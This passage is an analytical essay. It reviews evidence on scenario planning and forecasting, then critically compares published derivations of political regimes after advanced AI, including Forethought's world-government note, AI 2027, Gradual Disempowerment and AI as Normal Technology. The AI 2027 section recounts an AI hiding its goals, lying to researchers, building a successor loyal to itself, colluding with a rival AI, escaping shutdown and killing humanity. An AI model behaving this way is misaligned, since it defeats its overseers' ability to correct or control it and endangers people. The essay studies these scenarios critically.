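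Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field experiments with working experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments for the next thirty years. In the first two, each expert recommended for or against every project and said how confident they were. The researchers randomly assigned the experts to different scenarios, keeping a similar mix of employers in each group. Each group discussed its own scenario, voted on which projects would be useful or wasteful in it, and answered the original questions again. Everyone then saw the results from all the scenarios and answered a third time.

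The experts at an ocean port changed almost 70 per cent of 285 judgements between the first and third rounds, but their average confidence stayed at 81 per cent. Those at a state transport department changed 55 per cent of 343 judgements, again with no significant overall change in confidence. So if these experts were overconfident to begin with, the scenarios did not correct it.

The results of the second round are more worrying for anyone who reads only one scenario. When experts at the port changed their minds about a project that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all changes. For projects the group had found wasteful, 69 per cent of changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. The experts had been assigned their scenarios at random, so their advice about a port that will be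 in use for decades depended partly on chance. Some of the effect may come from experts staying consistent with votes they had just cast. Those who had begun by calling themselves certain changed only 37 per cent of their judgements.

Seeing several scenarios can also distort people's forecasts. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming either a best or a worst case. Their forecast for one case depended on whether they had also seen the other. The two cases describe separate futures, so seeing one shouldn't change the forecast for the other.

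### When the probabilities add up to too much

Tetlock ran scenario exercises in which political experts estimated the probabilities of broad outcomes for Canada and Japan, then worked through more specific ways each outcome could come about. Breaking possibilities into parts like this, called unpacking, raised the experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes to a total of more than 100 per cent.

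Suppose a commentator gives the president a 60 per cent chance of staying past the term limit and a 40 per cent chance of leaving. Asked about particular routes to staying, the commentator gives 25 per cent to an amendment, 20 to a court ruling, 20 to an emergency and 15 to simply ignoring the constitution. Each figure seems modest, but together they add up to 80 per cent, and adding the 40 per cent for leaving brings the total to 120. Scaling everything down to 100 still puts the president's chance of staying at 67 per cent instead of 60, only because the commentator split staying into separate routes but didn't do the same for leaving.

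*Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about these exercises, reports that they led people to assign higher probabilities to events that then did not happen. The effect was strongest among foxes working on their own subject, the kind of experts who had otherwise forecast best. Hedgehogs avoided the error by dismissing odd possibilities out of hand. The post concludes that people can be too open-minded as well as too sure of themselves, and that scenario consultants are overconfident about their own method.

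The accuracy result depends on the outcomes of a few cases, and one was close. In 1995, 49.4 per cent of Quebec's voters chose independence. If slightly more had, the experts whom the exercise had made more worried about Canada would probably have looked wise. The totals above 100 per cent are stronger evidence, because they are wrong however events turn out.

Unpacking may be more useful for thinking about the past. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. People also misremember how uncertain they once were. A class on forecasting published by Edge recommends imagining alternatives to what happened as a remedy, but warns that doing the same for the future can lead people to assign too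 much probability to too many possibilities. Someone reviewing the Soviet collapse could use this exercise to recover how open the outcome had seemed in 1985.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The best test of accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers in the tournament to scenario training, probability training or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). In the first year, about 1,600 people in this comparison answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

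The scenario and probability modules each took about 45 minutes. The scenario module taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees, and it warned them against predicting too much change and against probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. The probability module taught people to start from comparable cases, average several estimates and avoid mistakes such as ignoring base rates.

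Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are first-year averages for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | When they forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
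|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone | Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Alone, but shown others' forecasts | First week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, but shown others' forecasts | Last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| In teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Overall, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training by a smaller but statistically significant margin. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training, which helped again. Working in teams also improved accuracy, and in the last week it helped considerably more than either kind of training.

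The result is only limited evidence against scenario planning, because a 45-minute lesson is very different from months of work at Shell. Part of the scenario lesson also covered probability, so the two modules overlapped. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and imagining unfamiliar futures should matter less over three months, when conditions usually stay much the same, than over thirty years. Nobody has run a comparable experiment over thirty years.

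### Do people make better decisions?

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may support a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but oppose one that "loses 400 of 600". Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. A lively method can lead people to rate a decision highly even if it later turns out badly.

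In Phadnis and colleagues' third experiment, 27 experts at a federal transport agency chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports, before and after a workshop. Their four options ranged from committing money to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure and choosing projects later. The share of choices for specific projects fell from 65 per cent before the workshop to 50 per cent after it, while the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

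The study had no control group, and the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, so some experts may have guessed what a scenario workshop was supposed to teach them. The 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, which makes the statistics look stronger than they are. Flexibility isn't always better. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have stuck with specific projects because American roads and bridges needed repair in any future.

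Ideally, researchers would compare how organisations fared with and without scenarios. One field study found faster growth and higher profits among firms that used them. But successful firms can better afford scenario teams, so their success may have led them to use scenarios.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

If stories distort people's sense of probability, one remedy is to assign each story a probability. The best-known argument over this followed the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000, which came without probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policy-makers had to know how likely dangerous warming was, and that if experts didn't tell them, they would make worse guesses of their own.

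If all scenarios are treated as equally likely, their probabilities depend on how the writers divided them up. The IPCC's set has four families, one of which, A1, has three versions. If the four families are equally likely, A1 gets 25 per cent. If A1's versions count as separate scenarios, there are six in all and A1 gets 50 per cent. The version that relies on fossil fuels gets 17 per cent if all six are equally likely, but 8 per cent if the four families are equally likely and A1's share is split evenly among its versions.

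Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied to Schneider in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, and nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. The factors behind emissions also depend on one another and on human choices. They feared that probabilities assigned by experts would only conceal the uncertainty.

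The two sides were partly using different ideas of probability. Grübler and Nakicenovic wanted probabilities to be frequencies, while Schneider was willing to use an expert's degree of belief. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, trace doubts about probabilities for unique events to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. They also give the opposing view, that every event is unique in some way and its probability depends on which past events one compares it with. A life insurer, for example, gives a probability to a particular customer's death, although that death can happen only once.

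The forecasting tournament supports Schneider's view over short periods. The events were one-off, such as Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, yet people's probabilities for them were informative, and some people were reliably better at giving them. The most accurate 2 per cent in the first year stayed far ahead in the second, when they worked in teams, so their lead was not due to luck alone. But there is no such record for forecasts of 2100, so nobody can check whether an expert who says "20 per cent" about that date is good at judging such probabilities.

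Long-range forecasts are also sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the gap is reasonable, because employers need time to adopt a technology. But asking about the same milestone in different ways also moved the answers by ten to fifteen years.

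In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith criticized scenarios more broadly in the journal *Climatic Change*. They argued that past projections of energy use had been systematically overconfident and that detailed storylines would make this worse. A reader who has followed one story to high emissions can easily imagine that story again, and forgets the many other ways emissions could rise. A handful of such stories can therefore make the range of possible futures seem narrower than it is. Morgan and Keith preferred to estimate probabilities or ranges for the quantity of interest, and to search for the different causal paths that could lead to the same result.

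For a regime, that means starting from "nobody can remove the president" and looking for routes to it. In the previous examples, this revealed the court ruling that the commentator had missed. But the unpacking experiments suggest that a long list of routes can also inflate their total probability. A forecaster therefore needs to list the ways the president could leave just as thoroughly, and then make the probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

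Planners answer that a set of scenarios does not have to persuade anyone that one story is likely. Wright and colleagues accept that writing a story can make people too confident in it, but point out that several scenarios offer different, competing chains of causes. Shell's Arie de Geus described the purpose as "changing minds, not making plans". On this view, a manager who asks for the probability of each scenario has misunderstood what the scenarios are for.

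Some planners do use numbers. Wright and colleagues describe two other schools, the French La Prospective and an American method called probabilistic modified trends, that try to identify the most probable scenarios. Even planners who assign no probabilities may use them implicitly. A forum post called *Scenario planning* reports that some guidelines ask for scenarios of roughly equal probability, so a set at 25, 35 and 40 per cent would be acceptable but one at 1, 10 and 89 per cent would not. To follow that advice, planners need at least a rough estimate of each scenario's probability.

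Making the probabilities conditional resolves much of the dispute. Emissions in 2100 depend on what governments do, so an overall probability combines uncertainty about the climate and the economy with uncertainty about the choices of the people who will read it. "How likely is high warming if governments adopt no new policies?" is a more useful question for a government, and an expert can answer it without predicting politics.

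### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, has developed a way to build a tree of such questions. Its researchers ask people who know a subject which events before a given date would most change their forecast of some distant outcome. They turn the suggestions into precise questions, measure how informative each would be, and put the best one at the first fork. Then they repeat the process on both branches, assuming on one that the event has happened and on the other that it hasn't.

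The measure is called the value of information. It asks how much better the final forecast should become, on average, once the forecaster learns the answer. With the Brier score, the value of a yes-or-no question is proportional to:

P(yes) × (p₁ − p)² + P(no) × (p₀ − p)²

Here p is the present probability of the final outcome, p₁ is the probability after a "yes", and p₀ is the probability after a "no". No question can be worth more than p × (1 − p), the value of learning the final outcome itself, so the result can be given as a percentage of that maximum. Other scoring rules give somewhat different percentages.

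Suppose a forecaster gives one-person rule in the term-limit country a 35 per cent chance within twenty years and is considering three questions about the next two years.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | One-person rule if "yes" | One-person rule if "no" | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will parliament renew the decree powers twice? | 30% | 70% | 20% | 23% |
| Will the governing party win the election? | 80% | 40% | 15% | 4% |
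| Will the president suspend the constitution? | 2% | 95% | 34% | 3% |

For the first question, the sum is 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.15², or 0.0525, out of a maximum of 0.2275. This is five times the sum for the election question, although newspapers would follow the election far more closely. The party will probably win, and the forecaster would learn little from a win. A suspension of the constitution would leave the forecaster almost certain, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster will probably learn little from that question.

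The third event can still matter despite its low value, because the measure is an average over what might happen. Someone who would need to leave the country if the constitution fell should watch for the event anyway. The forecaster also supplies every number in the table. If the decree powers have less to do with one-person rule than the forecaster believes, the question will look valuable even though its answer is uninformative. It helps to ask several people with different views and see which questions they would all learn from.

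### From scenarios to forecastable questions

J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a different combination in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article. They start with scenarios, which suggest what might matter, and then derive clusters of short-term questions from each. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the answers show which scenario the world is moving towards. This makes signposts more exact, since forecasters estimate beforehand how likely each one is.

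The answer to one question is usually weak evidence, which is the reason for using clusters of questions. Suppose the newspaper's owners choose three events: another renewal of the decree powers, the sale of a television channel to a friend of the president, and the appointment of a loyalist to the constitutional court. If each is twice as likely in a country heading for one-person rule as in one that isn't, and they are otherwise independent, seeing all three multiplies the odds by eight. The forecaster's probability that the country is heading for one-person rule then rises from 35 to 81 per cent. But if the same minister arranged all three events, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and the rise should be much smaller.

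Forecasting questions must also bear on a decision. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because a 20 per cent chance of an event doesn't show whether any action would change that probability. They recommend asking how a forecast would change under different investments or diplomatic strategies, and combining such questions with scenario planning. They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. For example, if AI systems completed software projects that take several weeks without human help, scenarios that assume slow progress would need revising. The report doesn't test whether agencies that follow these recommendations make better decisions. Language models wrote most of its first draft, which RAND researchers then checked and revised.

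### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust decision making leaves probabilities until after the analysis. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for decisions where the people involved can't agree on the odds or on how the system works. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain factors. They then look for the conditions under which the policy fails, revise it to deal with them, and test it again.

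A water agency east of Los Angeles used the method to test its long-term plan. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. The agency could then consider measures against that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

The newspaper's owners could test the printing works in the same way. Suppose they run 1,000 futures, varying the growth of advertising, the price of paper and how long the president stays in office, and the works loses money in 420. They search the results and find that 340 of those failures are among the 400 futures in which the president stays and advertising grows by less than 1 per cent a year. These two conditions cover 81 per cent of the failures, and the works loses money in 85 per cent of the futures that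 meet them. Together the conditions also form a scenario, but the owners found it by looking for where their plan fails, without having to choose two axes beforehand.

The 400 futures out of 1,000 do not give this scenario a 40 per cent probability, since the analyst decided which futures to run. The owners still have to judge how likely its conditions are, but a rough judgement is enough. If building makes 10 million on average outside those conditions and loses 15 million within them, while renting presses makes 2 million in either case, building has the better average return as long as the probability of the conditions is below 32 per cent. If two owners put that probability at 5 and 25 per cent, both estimates favour building on average. If they put it at 20 and 50 per cent, their disagreement affects the choice, and they can look for a third plan, such as building a smaller works, that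 would do tolerably well either way.

All this depends on the model. Hydrologists can calculate roughly what happens to a reservoir when rainfall drops by a tenth, but nobody has comparable equations for what a constitutional court does when the president threatens its budget. An analyst can vary the strength of the threat's effect on the court from run to run, or try several rival models. A policy that works in all these tests deserves more trust than one tested against four narrative scenarios, but it can still fail in a way that none of the models includes.

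## What regimes have been derived for the world after advanced AI?

Nobody has a tested model of politics after advanced AI, so people who predict a future regime mostly reason in words, from one assumption to the next. Two well-known derivations begin with a sudden jump in what AI can do and end with a small group, or an AI system, ruling the world. A third begins with gradual change and ends with citizens losing influence over their governments. A fourth also begins with gradual change but ends with today's institutions still in charge.

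### A project that becomes a world government

The shortest chain of assumptions is in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought, which describes it as work in progress. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people do.

1. One project builds AGI first and manages to align it, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend.
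2. Somebody must have the last word when the AI's written principles are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, so the board controls the AGI and whatever systems come after it.
3. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that it soon leads to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.
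4. The project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, unless they check it quickly.
5. The project decides what happens to the world next. Unless it chooses to give power away, for instance by publishing its models, it is a world government in practice.

In the resulting regime, the board has final authority over everyone and exercises it through AI systems that obey it. Outsiders can replace the board only if its own rules allow them to. Forethought suggests that such a project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It admits that this is speculative.

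The support for this scenario consists almost entirely of causal mechanisms, since no company or government has ever had such a lead. The weakest step is from AGI to domination. Forethought says this step depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. It claims only that nobody can rule out an intelligence explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. That supports the claim that a project could become a world government, but predicting that it will do so by default would require evidence that such explosions are likely. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely", but doesn't argue for that in the note. It also lists other possible outcomes, including one in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors catch up and existing governments adapt without much difficulty.

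The outcome also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. A government's project doesn't face that check, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make computer chips, until they got access to the model. A group of governments would be harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer countries outside to object.

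Forethought tentatively argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, there is more reason to want a coalition of democracies to lead it, rather than a company or a single country. A company's AGI might answer to its chief executive, or to a board that the chief executive could outwit, whereas several governments could resist one member that turned authoritarian. Forethought also tentatively favours a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate after some years, when AI could help them design a better one. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could win control by creating digital citizens. Forethought acknowledges that these shares could become very unfair if populations later diverged.

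The coalition Forethought recommends makes autocracy less likely, but by Forethought's reasoning it also removes some of the countries that might have prevented a world government. Forethought also wants the project to credibly reassure outsiders that it will respect their sovereignty, so that they don't steal the model or bomb the data centres. But Forethought assumes that the project will be able to do as it likes, and the note doesn't explain what would make the project's promises credible once it could safely break them.

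Wendt thought a despotic world state would break down because its subjects would resist. This reason would be much weaker if AI systems did the work and the fighting, because the board would not need its subjects' cooperation.

### How a team wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a far more detailed derivation, told as a story of the next few years, at first almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

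The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and wrote the scenario again from the start. More than 100 people commented on drafts. Because the team chose the most likely development at each step, the story may not end in the most likely regime.

The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo explains that when the story reached the strangest parts of 2027, the team would stop writing, play some games, and then resume with new ideas. In one game, players asked their AIs to invent a reliable lie detector, which Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had been thinking about until then. Two rival governments could then check whether each other's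 leaders were keeping a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to agree. The president also used the device to test people's loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

AI 2027 tells one concrete story because, it says, most claims about the future are frustratingly vague. It reports that having to describe every step revealed questions that would otherwise have been missed, and that dated predictions let other people check later who was right. It compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go, which it also considers worth attempting.

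They don't claim that the story as a whole is likely. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of exactly this scenario is "extremely small". Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that the story roughly follows the timing they considered most likely (their mode), and that their median dates for the arrival of AGI were somewhat later. They have more confidence in the part up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and they thought progress in 2027 might plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe.

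### One vote, two rulers

Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same four links:

1. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. In March 2027 its systems match the best human programmers at much lower cost, and by September its newest system is better at AI research than any human.
2. China steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays about two months behind, so neither side wants to slow down.
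3. Training rewards success at tasks but often can't tell honesty from its appearance. A system called Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own, which it hides.
4. Researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence of this, and someone leaks it. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to go on using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials come to depend on it, and the armed forces adopt it because China is arming as well. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange a peace treaty whose main term is that a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though people believe it will serve both countries. It waits until robots can run the economy, and in mid-2030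 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. Outside researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and build AI whose reasoning they can read. The president merges the leading American AI companies' projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, but the extra computing power has begun to restore it by early 2028. OpenBrain has superintelligence by April 2028, and in July its AI makes a deal with China's AI, which betrays the Chinese government. Protests and a bloodless coup lead to elections in China in about 2030, and countries join a world government called the United Nations but clearly controlled by the United States.

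| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who has final authority | Consensus-1 | The Oversight Committee, at least at first |
| Over whom | Everyone, until it kills them | The United States and, through the world government, other countries |
| By what means | Robots, weapons and captured governments | Superintelligent AI that obeys the committee |
| How others can replace the holders | They can't | Unsettled |

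The last entry is unsettled because *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee gives up its power. The committee has 10 to 20 members, half of them technology executives and half officials, including the president. Any member can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes plotting harder. Members who favour democracy might alert Congress, and a divided committee could not turn the AI against Congress. But members might also seize power out of ambition or fear of what a superintelligent investigator would find in their past. *AI 2027* presents both outcomes as plausible. The slowdown ending therefore predicts a world government, but not whether anyone can vote it out.

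The two endings also have different purposes. The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. This was harder to write because they had to steer a bad situation towards a good result. The slowdown ending is therefore partly a search for a route to a chosen outcome, though the authors don't recommend that route. It would be a mistake to treat the two endings as equally likely, and the authors did not do so.

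Carlsmith's six premises ended with humans permanently losing power but did not specify what would rule instead. The race ending does specify this, but it requires many more assumptions.

### The links that critics attack

Most criticism has concerned the pace. According to Sun, the blogger titotal argued that errors in the team's model of AI progress had created a dangerous illusion of certainty. The model forecast when AI would match the best programmers, partly from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one of its two main versions, that length doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time for all the doublings together is then:

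4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The length of the tasks AI can do becomes infinite after 45 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take people 15 minutes or a thousandth of a second. The model stopped using the curve before that point, once AI reached the level of the best programmers. But much of the result depended on the assumed 10 per cent, and the original model included no uncertainty about it. Lifland accepted some of the criticism and revised the model, and in December 2025 his team, the AI Futures Project, announced a substantially improved one.

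A forecast that is too fast doesn't by itself change who rules at the end. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* makes a broader complaint, that the story is unrealistically smooth because imagining the most plausible next step each time leaves out wars, scandals, tariffs and other surprises. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the essay gives only its author's views.) Surprises can speed AI up, but the essayist thinks they can slow it down much more. Putting a particular surprise into the story would make it feel more realistic but even less likely. *AI 2027*'s point about modes and medians answers the complaint as far as dates go, but it doesn't show that the same people would still be in charge after a blockade of Taiwan or a disputed election.

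The essayist also doubts that one company would pull ahead, because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and companies release their models to attract staff and investors. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind, but the essayist expects them to be much closer. This matters for the regime because one committee can control the most advanced AI only if nobody else has anything comparable. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race, in which two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. It notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

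Despite these objections, the MIRI essayist expects much the same outcome as the race ending, with AI in control and humans powerless, but thinks a superintelligence might domesticate people instead of releasing a plague. The essayist considers the slowdown ending full of optimistic miracles, and argues that a real Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, seen that a committee might shut it down, and escaped first. *AI 2027* also says that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

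Political decisions are the least supported part of the story. The team published separate research on computing power, timelines, security and the goals AI systems might have, but Sun points out that it had no comparable forecast of politics. Kokotajlo replied that the team had consulted think-tank staff, congressional aides and policy specialists, and then made its best guess. In an early draft, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law, but the governor vetoed the actual bill, and the published story has no meaningful regulation. Yet the committee's vote decides which of the two regimes emerges, and the world would have a different ruler if two of the ten members changed their minds.

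### Would everyone else be defenceless?

The race ending also depends on Consensus-1 being able to defeat everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He notes that the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and argues that a world with that technology should also be able to protect itself against a plague.

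Buterin describes defences that people are already developing. Better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, instant tests by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, which multiply to 18. Someone with measles infects up to about 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would barely spread. Sensors that recognise unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard to infect the world without being noticed. These figures are rough guesses, but Buterin's argument doesn't need the defences to be perfect, because an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

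As Buterin acknowledges, these defences would work only if somebody independent of Consensus-1 ran them. Local authorities would have to control physical security, Consensus-1 would have to be unable to hack them all, and it must not have persuaded everyone that defence is unnecessary. In the race ending, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart win their governments' trust well before the attack, and Consensus-1 then replaces both AIs. *AI 2027* says winning that trust would need no magical powers of persuasion, and the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

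So the disagreement is about whether every important institution would come to rely on the same AI. Buterin thinks that is still open. Governments could all buy security from one supplier, or they could build some of it locally with open-source technology. He also wants people to have their own AI to check what they hear, so that a person facing a brilliant persuader has an adviser that is only slightly less brilliant. If he is right, authority would probably stay divided among several powers. Better protection against disease would not be enough to keep it divided, because people could survive the plague and still have no way to remove Consensus-1.

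Buterin argues that if a well-meaning project won the race and became strong enough to keep everyone safe, as many people hope, it would also be too strong for anyone to stop if its AI turned out to have the wrong goals. This also applies to Forethought's argument.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the story's first months with what had happened. Measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after the story's publication. If all progress ran at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would take 49 months instead, and superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029.

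AI 2027's self-assessment covers only its predictions for 2025. It tests the early links in the chain, that AI will keep improving quickly and that companies will use it for research. Nobody can yet grade the later predictions about Agent-4's hidden goals, the committee's vote or the rule of Consensus-1. Kokotajlo's earlier record doesn't test these later predictions either. His 2021 scenario correctly predicted export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and AI that reasons step by step in words. Those predictions were about technology and policy, and Collins's record shows that being right about one subject is weak evidence of being right about another.

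Slower AI progress could also change the resulting regime. With an extra year and a half, competitors might catch up, legislators might act, and the public might learn what the companies can do. Buterin says his objections become stronger the longer superintelligence takes.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control without an intelligence explosion and without any AI plotting against them. Their argument about the state runs roughly like this:

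1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most kinds of work.
2. Companies and governments adopt it, because those that hold back fall behind.
3. Governments then get most of their revenue from AI instead of from people's wages, and use AI in place of soldiers, police and officials.
4. Citizens can no longer put pressure on the state by withholding taxes, labour or obedience, so the state has less reason to serve them.
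5. The economy and culture drift away from human needs in the same way, and each makes the others harder to correct, until people can't regain their influence.

In the country with the two-term limit, a general strike today would stop the trains and cut off the taxes that pay the police. If software ran the trains and the taxes came from data centres, the president could wait until hunger ended the strike.

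Kulveit and colleagues predict that humans will lose the ability to steer their institutions, but they don't name a new ruler, so the end regime is harder to describe than in *AI 2027*. Parliaments and elections may survive, and a dictator need not emerge. This would still be a change of regime by the definition used here, because the formal ways of replacing those in authority would no longer work.

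The main support is a mechanism, backed by an analogy with states that live on oil. Such governments can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. *AI 2027* uses the same comparison in its slowdown ending, where the government will soon get almost all its revenue from AI companies. But Norway was an established democracy when oil companies made their first big find off its coast in 1969, and it is still one. Oil money seems to do less damage where voters already have strong institutions, and the same might be true of money from AI. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and fight, so the analogy can't show what would happen if it needed them for almost nothing.

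The weakest step is from lost bargaining power to lost political control. Citizens whose votes still count could tax AI companies, keep certain jobs for humans, or insist on human juries and officers. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition punishes countries that do this. That is plausible for armies, but competition eliminates states slowly, and a country is unlikely to disappear because it keeps human judges. Citizens would also have AI to advise them, so they might notice the danger in time. Whether they could still act depends on timing. Workers' support for such rules would carry weight while the state needs their labor, but rules proposed later would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

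### Institutions that stay in charge

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reach the least dramatic end. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They mean that people can control AI and that its effects will take decades to spread. In links, their argument is:

1. Better AI models don't change the economy until someone turns them into useful products.
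2. People and organisations adopt those products slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to change how they work.
3. The effects therefore arrive over decades, which gives courts, regulators and companies time to adapt.
4. People keep AI under control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Supervising AI becomes a growing part of human work.
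5. No AI system or AI project gains unchecked power, and existing institutions remain in charge.

This chain has the best historical support. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. The support depends on whether AI is similar to technologies like the electric motor. Unlike a motor, AI may be able to help organisations plan the changes needed to adopt it.

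The weakest assumption in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that slow adoption across society prevents anyone from gaining unchecked power. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can race ahead by using its AI for its own research, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a very capable system has power only if people give it access to money, machines and weapons. In *AI 2027* people do give it that access, because the United States and China fear each other. The argument that institutions will be cautious is therefore least convincing when they feel threatened.

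"Existing institutions" also covers regimes from democracies to hereditary monarchies, and slow change doesn't protect any of them. If countries kept falling to a lower category of regime at the recent rate, about a third would do so within twenty years, even if AI had no effect. Normal technologies have transformed politics before. Factories and railways took decades to spread, and by the end of that time mass parties, universal suffrage and total war had changed how most of Europe was governed.

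*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* disagree less than they first appear to. In November 2025, members of both teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree about how soon such systems will come and how quickly ability turns into power. Evidence on those questions should arrive within years, because researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research and how much authority organisations hand over to it.

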